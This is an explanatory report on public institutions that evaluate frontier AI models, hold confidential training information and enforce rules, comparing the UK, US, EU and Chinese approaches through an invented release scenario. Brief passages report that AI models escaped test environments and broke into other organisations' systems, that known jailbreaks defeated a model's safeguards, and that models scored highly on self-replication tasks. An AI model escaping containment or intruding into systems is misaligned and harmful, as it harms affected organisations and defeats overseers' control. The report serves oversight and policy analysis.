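# Institutions for evaluating frontier AI, holding confidential training information and enforcing rules on developers

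## What a body overseeing frontier AI would have to do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and know far more about their products than any government does. These companies choose the training data, run most of the safety tests and set the release date. Several governments have created public bodies to gain some oversight of this work, and those bodies differ considerably in their legal powers and practical capacity.

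A body overseeing frontier AI would have three functions. It would design and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It would hold confidential training information, meaning non-public facts about how a developer made a model, and be accountable if they leak. It would also enforce rules by making developers disclose information or by holding back a release until the developer meets some condition. One agency could do all of this, or a country could split the work among a testing institute, a regulator and private firms.

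### One release, step by step

Suppose that a company called Larkfield plans to release a model, L5, in ten weeks, and that a public body wants to know whether L5 could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. (Company and model are invented.)

The body first has to know that L5 exists. If the law requires Larkfield to give notice, the body hears in week one. Otherwise it depends on Larkfield's goodwill or on the newspapers. Larkfield then hands over a description of L5's training data. Somebody has to receive that file on a secure machine, decide which evaluators may open it, and log who does. In the file, Larkfield claims to have removed papers on laboratory methods in virology. The file also lists a large crawl of web forums where users have posted the questions and answers from a well-known biology test. The evaluators drop that test and write new questions, which takes three of their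 ten weeks.

L5 does badly on the new questions, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge or because Larkfield trained it to refuse such requests. So the evaluators ask for a version without the refusal training, and for permission to train it a little further on harmless biology text. After that the score jumps, so the knowledge was probably there all along, and the filter probably missed much of what Larkfield meant it to catch. The evaluators ask for the filter's logs, but Larkfield, now four weeks from launch, refuses to provide them.

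What the body can do next depends on its legal powers. Under a disclosure requirement, it can insist on seeing the logs. Under a gating requirement, it can keep L5 off the market until Larkfield repairs the safeguards and the evaluators have tested again. With neither, it can only write to Larkfield about its concerns. The work continues after launch. Larkfield will keep changing L5, so somebody has to check that the version on sale resembles the one the evaluators saw. The data file also stays sensitive for years.

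Without custody of the training information, the evaluators would have used the spoiled test and had no claim about filtering to check. Without evaluators, that information would be of little use, because a list of sources is weak evidence of what a model learned from them, and a regulator who blocks a release without test results will struggle to justify it in court. Without enforcement, the company decides what evaluators see and for how long. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

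### What training information contains

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other material. Composition data is the part of training information that covers which sources developers used, in what proportions and after what filtering. Filtering includes removing duplicates, junk and material on dangerous subjects. Many developers add synthetic data, which is text that other models wrote. Later comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. The tasks are also confidential. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, during training, and an evaluator can use these to find out at what stage a worrying ability appeared.

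Charnock and colleagues describe several levels at which a developer can share information about its training data. At the minimal level, evaluators get little more than lists of the excluded topics and websites, the included "dual-use" topics (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) and the subjects covered in later training. At the next level, they also learn what share of the data is dual-use and how much of that the filters missed. The fullest level adds a complete quantitative breakdown of the data, the rules for selecting and filtering it, the methods for generating synthetic data, and a way to query the datasets under supervision.

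Hardly any of this is public. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. Three releases met the criterion on the mix of subject domains, and none met the criterion on overlap between training data and test questions. Anyone can download the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of all 41 models, so the sample leaves out the closed models that matter most for oversight. Disclosure also doesn't reliably improve with time. Meta named the training data sources for its first Llama model and gave their proportions, but its later reports have no equivalent breakdown.

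#### Why the mixture is worth money

Developers have reason to keep their training mixtures secret because a good mixture is hard to find. A developer wants the shares of each data source that give the model the lowest error on fresh text. Measuring that error exactly for any one mixture requires a full training run, so developers train small models on sample mixtures, fit a curve to the results and predict the rest. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) surveys several such methods and describes poor mixtures at full scale as a direct waste of computing power. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a study of why these small experiments fail to scale, also describes trial-and-error search as costly. A rival who obtained the finished mixture would skip much of that search. A leak would therefore be damaging, but it would not let the rival copy the model, because the rival would still need the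 sources and the filters, and a mixture tuned for one volume of data may not suit another.

Some confidential training information can also be inferred from a model's output. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and sorted them by subject. The share of web content in the output closely tracked its share in the real training data (a correlation of 0.92), though finer features of style matched less well. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, lists further attempts to infer the data mixtures of closed models. These methods recover a rough profile. Named sources, filter rules and training tasks are harder to guess, so a regulator leaking them would matter more.

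*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates access to training data as high-risk both because a rival could use the data to build a similar model and because someone could accidentally expose it. The ratings, which the paper calls indicative, come from workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. Google supported the project, which covered private evaluators but not regulators.

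Copyright gives developers a second reason not to disclose their training data. An author who sues has to show that the company copied a particular work, and a list of sources may be the best evidence. How the company got its copies can also matter. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American suit by book authors, the judge held in 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. A public body with records of what developers trained on would therefore have possible evidence for lawsuits to which it is not a party, and developers will want to know who could obtain those records.

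#### What an evaluator could learn from it

Larkfield's forum crawl is an example of contamination. The model may have seen the test, so a high score may reflect memory. Evaluators can partly avoid this by using unpublished questions. Scale AI, a data company, did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with the US government's testing center. Its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the test had to be "not a thing that the models have ever seen before". New questions guard against memorised answers, but they don't show whether a developer trained the model on very similar questions during reinforcement learning. To check that, an evaluator needs the list of tasks used in that training.

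Knowing how the training data were filtered also helps an evaluator, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge and one trained to withhold it may both fail to answer a dangerous question. A model never trained on the material would have to learn it from scratch, while one that was trained on it and then trained to refuse may reveal it after a clever prompt or some further training. Information about what the training data contained gives the evaluator reason to suspect one or the other, but the evaluator has to test the model to confirm it.

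### How deep an evaluator can look

How much an evaluator can establish depends on its level of access to the model. With black-box access, it can question the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Results then depend heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. An evaluator who prompts badly will underestimate the model.

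Grey-box access also shows evaluators some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and often lets them train it further on their own data. With the probabilities, an evaluator can estimate directly how likely a rare, dangerous answer is, without asking the same question a thousand times. White-box access gives evaluators the whole model, so they can watch and alter its internal states and find behaviour that questioning alone misses. It also carries the greatest risk of theft, although a developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface.

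Charnock and colleagues consider access to the model, information about it and time separately, then combine them into three levels, AL1 to AL3, which Hurel and colleagues adopt. The separate measures are more useful than the combined levels for judging real arrangements, because an institute may have excellent access to a model and know almost nothing about its training data.

### Duties to disclose and conditions on release

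A disclosure requirement legally obliges a developer to give information to a regulator or the public. A gating requirement bars a developer from training a model further, releasing it or selling it until a stated condition is met. Disclosure costs less and delays nobody, but the developer still decides whether to proceed. Under gating, the state makes that decision, so it must define what result is good enough and must take the blame if it holds back a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through.

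A government can test models before release without gating them. Under Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026, the US government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before they go to selected partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). But participation is voluntary, and the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). China does gate models, under interim measures on generative AI in force since August 2023. Providers of services offered to the public that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The EU is in between. Developers need no licence, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate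 models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

### Authority on paper and ability in practice

Powers like these do not guarantee that a regulator knows what is going on, and a legal right to information is of little use when the developer does not have it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that they had. But she also told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar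 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers tests run before a model reaches the market, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a ministry, has priority access to leading models and assessed 30 of them between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, also works through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has asked outside experts for advice on evaluating the riskiest models.

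| | Evaluations | Custody of training information | Disclosure or gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Law: no power to demand a test. Practice: AISI tests by agreement. | Law: no duty on developers to hand it over. Practice: whatever they share. | Law: neither. Practice: neither. |
| US | Law: voluntary federal testing. Practice: CAISSI tests by agreement. | Law: no general federal duty to hand it over. Practice: whatever developers share. | Law: no federal gating; disclosure laws in California and New York. Practice: voluntary early access. |
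| EU | Law: the Commission may evaluate models. Practice: the AI Office is still seeking expert advice. | Law: the Commission may demand documents. Practice: it holds companies' first answers. | Law: disclosure duties, and power to restrict a model. Practice: requests for information. |
| China | Law: security assessment before public launch. Practice: tests weighted towards political content. | Law: officials may ask about data sources, size and type. Practice: little public evidence on safekeeping. | Law: gating by assessment and registration. Practice: in use for public chatbots. |

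Supporters of testing by agreement think developers will show more to a skilled institute that cannot punish them than to a regulator that can. Advocates of compelled disclosure reply that developers will stop cooperating when the facts are embarrassing, so a regulator needs the right to demand documents. Those who want developers to need permission before release think information comes too late if nobody can stop the launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent private auditors deep access to companies' secrets, partly to avoid relying on governments alone for expertise.

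## A government testing institute that works by agreement with developers

A government that wants to test frontier models can start by hiring scientists and seek legal powers later, or not at all. Britain has taken this approach with AISI, and the United States with CAISI.

### Why an institute might do better without powers

Larkfield, the invented developer, is ten weeks from launch, and its engineers suspect that the filter on L5's training data missed a lot of virology. Telling a regulator would give it evidence for a fine, so Larkfield's lawyers would want to read every message first and the engineers would learn to answer only the question asked. An institute that cannot fine Larkfield would help the engineers find out how bad the problem is. That help may be hard to find elsewhere, since government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. Representative Josh Gottheimer,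 a Democrat who wants compulsory testing, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

There is only indirect evidence that developers are more candid with such an institute. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to leading models and a new research agreement that expands its work with Google DeepMind. In the United States, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Companies seem to like these institutes, but a company might like a tester that cannot hurt it and still tell that tester very little. A proper check would compare the information one developer gives AISI with what it gives the EU's AI Office, but no such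 comparison seems to exist.

Supporters also argue that good scientists would rather work in a research institute than in a regulator. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that its set-up frees it from much of the civil service's usual bureaucracy and lets it act like "great startups within government", according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI also tells job applicants that it can "operate like a startup". Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff, and it now claims more than 100 technical staff. At about that time the AI Office had more than 125 staff for well over 100 responsibilities, and its safety unit still had no head. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, noted that many AISI staff may be able to work entirely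 on advanced models because they have no regulatory duties.

AISI has other advantages in hiring, though. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality, while the AI Office must hire EU citizens. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, but Friederike Grosse-Holz had gone from AISI to the AI Office. Freedom from enforcement work may attract some scientists, but the hiring rules probably explain more of the difference.

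The stronger argument for such an institute is speed. A ministerial decision was enough to create AISI, and CAISI has never had formal authorization from Congress, FedScoop reports. Britain still has no law on frontier models, so without AISI its government would have little first-hand knowledge of them. An institute can also change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, whereas a regulator may have to wait for a rule change.

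### From agreement to published result

A voluntary agreement typically covers which models the developer will share and how the testers must protect what they see. The developer gives the institute access to the model before launch. The institute tests the model and reports its findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix any problems, delay the release or go ahead anyway.

In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals, usually got past the safeguards the institutes tested. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their findings about a month later. A regulator with the power to block the release could have demanded repairs first, but the institutes could only tell Anthropic about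 the weakness before launch and the public afterwards.

The institute can advise against a launch, but the model's users have no say and usually don't know it is being tested. The developer has more influence over what is published, because an institute that publishes something damaging may have more trouble getting access to the next model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before release. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found nothing alarming or never saw the model. Parliament could fix this by requiring AISI to list the refusals, without giving it any power over companies.

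AISI also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use without an agreement. An evaluation in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, including which prompts and tools it uses, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Because these parts are separate, another team can run the same tasks on a different model, or give the same model better tools and see how much its score rises. Two governments that use Inspect can compare results without either having authority over the other's companies. Rost also notes that the software would survive if AISI lost political support. But Inspect does not provide access to unreleased models, so a university scientist with an ordinary account can still test only the models a developer has released.

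### What AISI has produced

AISI says it assessed 30 models in two years, which is more than one a month. That is a lot for a new public body, but the count doesn't show how long AISI had with each model or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

Its published findings are easier to judge. According to Rost, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with over ten years of experience. Models also succeeded more than 60% of the time on benchmark tasks that test the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, though AISI thought real-world copying remained unlikely. A more recent AISI study compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models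 from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives governments a rough estimate of how long they have after a new closed model appears before anyone can download a model with similar cyber abilities. AISI has also published a large study in *Science* on how AI models persuade people.

Rost graded six ways of governing AI, from American sentencing software to nuclear inspections, on a four-point scale. On accountability, Rost rated AISI "adequate", largely because of its published reports and Inspect. That put AISI, which has no powers, above the EU's AI Act, which carries large fines but was rated "strained". Rost rated developers' own voluntary commitments "failing". These are one author's judgments from April 2026, before the European Commission gained its powers over frontier developers, and the AI Act's grade reflects its slow start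 across many kinds of AI.

Japan has followed the same design with more modest aims. Its AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and has no regulatory powers. It is best known for its guidance for companies, including guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Most frontier developers are based outside Japan, so the institute is less likely to get early access to their models, and shared methods may be the most useful thing it can offer.

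### The American center's three names

The American center has changed more than AISI. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk, and leading companies agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its work shifted towards national security risks, foreign models and the needs of American industry. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The order presumably explains the center's current name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

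The center's leadership changed even faster. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, and dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. According to the *Washington Post*, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials removed Burns after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. If that is right, Burns lost the job because of experience that a tester of frontier models needs.

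His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official, everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also became the center's acting director. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported at the time that the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November.

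Meanwhile the center stopped publishing its evaluations. In June The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to wait until agencies had carried out Trump's June order on AI security. The Standing is a little-known website, and its account of who gave the instruction is unconfirmed. The halt is better established, because AP also reports it and says that Congress began asking about it in August. An institute can have good reason to withhold details that could help a criminal, such as how a model breaks into computers, but it can still publish its overall findings.

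In November, AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. AP doesn't describe any case of this, and outsiders would find one hard to spot now that publication has stopped.

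### The bill to put the center into law

Because no statute protects CAISSI, an administration can rename or redirect it at will. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give it a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would also rename the institution the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

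The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as written before the committee considered changes, would keep testing voluntary and give the director no power to make or enforce rules. Whatever a developer hands over would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the center could not make it public without the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. For Larkfield's engineers, this would remove much of the risk of being frank, because today information a company shares with a testing institute may reach an agency that would use it against the company. But the restriction would also leave the public less protected. If L5's filter logs revealed a serious danger, the center would know about it, but a regulator could not act on the logs Larkfield had supplied.

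The bill offers the center itself less protection. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so a halt like the one in 2026 would still be possible. The text sets no fixed term for the director and does not limit the grounds for dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns. The law would expire after five years. But the director would have a guaranteed place in White House interagency discussions on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

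Obernolte's earlier proposal, a discussion draft from 4 June, would have given the center $100 million a year and made large developers report critical safety incidents to it, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). H.R. 9363 has no such reporting duty and authorizes $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called that amount insufficient at the committee meeting and proposed restoring the $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

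The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. In September Obernolte said that the House might vote in December on a package combining it with related bills, but none of the bills the committee had approved had yet reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The prospects for a package have since worsened. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the original draft with Obernolte, has been reworking the draft's section on developers' safety duties and may go ahead without him.

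As of early December 2026, H.R. 9363 appears to have got no further than committee approval. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again. Its unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version could pass, though the incoming Democratic majority may want a center that can do more. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will take up AI safeguards in the new Congress, but that Trump will resist anything that might hinder the industry.

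### When a company or a minister changes course

The main objection to this approach is that the institute keeps its access and independence only as long as others want it to. Rost points out that companies can stop cooperating with AISI whenever they like. Rost grades AISI as "failing" on the power to correct or halt an AI system, below even the developers' voluntary commitments, because developers can at least alter their own models. The grade seems a little harsh, since AISI's findings may persuade a developer to make repairs, but Rost is right about AISI's legal position. A company also has the most reason to withdraw when it expects bad results.

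Defenders can reply that a developer that shuts out AISI loses useful advice, looks as if it has something to hide, and gives Parliament a reason to pass a law. These pressures have so far been enough for AISI to keep its priority access, although foreign testers' access to models was interrupted in 2026. The threat of a law is probably the most important pressure, and it is much weaker where a government has promised the industry light regulation. Companies can also look for other testers. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked AP what role government testing would then play.

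Ministers can change their minds as readily as companies can. By Rost's count, AISI's mandate changed twice in its first 15 months, and its scope now excludes bias and discrimination. Parliament did not vote on those changes because no Act had set the mandate. CAISSI fared much worse in 2026, through its own government's actions rather than a developer's withdrawal. The government removed a director and left the post without a permanent holder.

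Some people told AP that the White House's interest in CAISI is an opportunity, because being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is a reasonable argument. A small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, and a warning about a dangerous model is useful only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. An institute can also be close to political leaders and still publish. AISI has kept publishing even though it is part of a ministry and Jade Leung was advising the prime minister by 2025.

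CAISSI has moved closer to the White House while publishing nothing. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights get less attention as a result. A president may take more notice of CAISSI's findings now that it is closer to the White House, but Congress and the public can no longer check how he uses them. The move had brought the center no visible reward by November 2026, when AP put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

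## A regulator that can compel disclosure

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents, examine its model, and fine it for refusing either. The British and American testing institutes lack these legal powers. California, New York and South Korea have passed narrower disclosure laws.

### Why make disclosure a duty

A voluntary arrangement lets developers withhold embarrassing facts, and it can also put candid developers at a disadvantage. Suppose Larkfield admits that the filter on L5's training data missed a lot of virology, while a rival with an equally poor filter keeps quiet. Larkfield then faces awkward questions and perhaps a late launch, and loses customers to the rival. If both must disclose how well their filters work, neither gains by keeping quiet. The regulator can also compare the two filters, which is hard when each company picks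 its own format.

The EU's disclosure duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the power to enforce them, so there is some evidence of what happens without enforcement. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, but that larger ones hesitated to share information, including a training-data summary that the Act obliges them to publish. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. It assessed five from other developers, and only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open-source model, got top marks throughout.

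If small teams can write these summaries, cost is a poor explanation for the large companies' failure to publish them. Some of the missing summaries were not yet due, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But all three companies had released newer models by March. The Commission's access to models also depended on companies' willingness to offer it. In May OpenAI offered the Commission a cybersecurity model to examine, while Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

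### The EU procedure, step by step

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

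Larkfield would have to notify the Commission once it knew it was developing such a model. The AI Office usually starts with "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The mildest formal power is a request for information. *Article 91* lets the European Commission ask for the documentation that the Act already obliges a developer to keep, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state its purpose, list what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for a misleading answer. It could request Larkfield's filter logs, which no rule obliges Larkfield to publish, if it can explain why it needs them.

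If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. An alert is the panel's formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, but the text does not require the board's consent. The panel had only just held its first meeting when the powers began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so its alerts are still untried. The AI Office has also opened reporting channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products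 on someone else's model.

Article 92 mentions access to a model through its programming interface and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may demand the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that Larkfield could not see the evaluators' questions and work out what they suspected. These rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

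The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can keep secrets safe. Larkfield could object to an expert, but only the Commission could end the appointment.

Suppose the evaluators confirm that L5 can help an amateur make a pathogen. Article 93 lets the Commission require Larkfield to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Larkfield offers to retrain L5 and strengthen its safeguards, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this provision to EU competition law. Larkfield avoids a long dispute and the Commission gets the model fixed sooner, but both sides could claim success even if the offer was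 weak.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. If Larkfield turned over €10 billion a year, it could be fined up to €300 million. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for ignoring a request or denying access to a model as for any other breach, though Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for these. To fine Larkfield, the Commission must show intent or negligence, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

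All this could take many months, so the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the law. A developer would probably challenge such an order in court. It might argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power in rules of procedure, since the articles on which the regulation is based concern evaluations and fines.

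### What the public sees and what only the regulator sees

Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, even if it releases the model under an open-source licence. The European Commission wrote the template, which its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". A developer that trains a model further after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025). A company that substantially modifies another company's model reports only the data it added.

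The template has three parts. In the first, on general information, the developer identifies the model and gives the amount of text, images and other material in broad bands. One band for text runs from a billion tokens (short pieces of words) to ten trillion. In the second, on sources, the developer names the large public datasets, describes the private ones, and states whether it used customers' data or synthetic data. For web crawls, it lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each, with a lighter rule for small companies. The third part covers how the developer respected copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that developers can add more.

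The summary therefore contains some composition data, mainly the names and kinds of sources, but not their proportions. The Commission designed it largely for copyright holders, and it suits them. A newspaper may learn that Larkfield scraped its website, though not which articles it used. An evaluator checking whether L5's training data included the biology test might find the forum in the list of domains, but the summary would not show how much virology got past the filter.

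The regulator can see more. Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It covers how they obtained and selected their data, how much they used, its scope and main characteristics, and how they cleaned and filtered it. It also covers the computing power that went into training. (Developers of some open-source models need not keep this file, but the exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk.)

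Many companies organise this material with the Model Documentation Form in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office and which are for companies that build on the model. For training data, the AI Office can see the types of source, how the data was selected and filtered, and the range of subjects and languages. But the form has no entry for the exact share of each source or the filter's error rate, so it falls well short of the fullest level of sharing that Charnock and colleagues describe.

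Signatories that make the most advanced models also send the AI Office a model report around the time of release. The report sets out the risks the developer considered, the evaluations it ran, its safeguards, and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It describes the training method and data only at a high level. An official reading Larkfield's report on L5 would learn much about its test scores but little about why it got them. The official could then request the filter logs under Article 91, and Article 78 would require the Commission to keep them confidential.

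### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, gives the date as 29 August, three days after Borak's report.

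In one set of requests, about safety and security, the AI Office asked how companies protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set was about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training-data summary nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The AI Office told them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright law.

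An October AFP report in The New Indian Express gives a different total of just over 30 for all subjects. Some companies may have received both kinds of question, since Mätzler describes extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk.

The companies had to reply, even though the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request, though it must not answer falsely. According to Mondaq, the AI Act makes a similar distinction for certain AI systems (products built on models) that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which governs requests about the models themselves, makes no such distinction. Under the text published by the European Commission, the developer "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer for failing to comply as well as for a false answer.

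By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to tell AFP what the replies contained, so outsiders cannot judge whether the companies disclosed anything they would not have volunteered. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, formal proceedings or a compulsory evaluation as a result.

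It is too early to call that timid. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. A better early test of the August requests would be whether the missing summaries appear, because anyone can check that without seeing confidential files.

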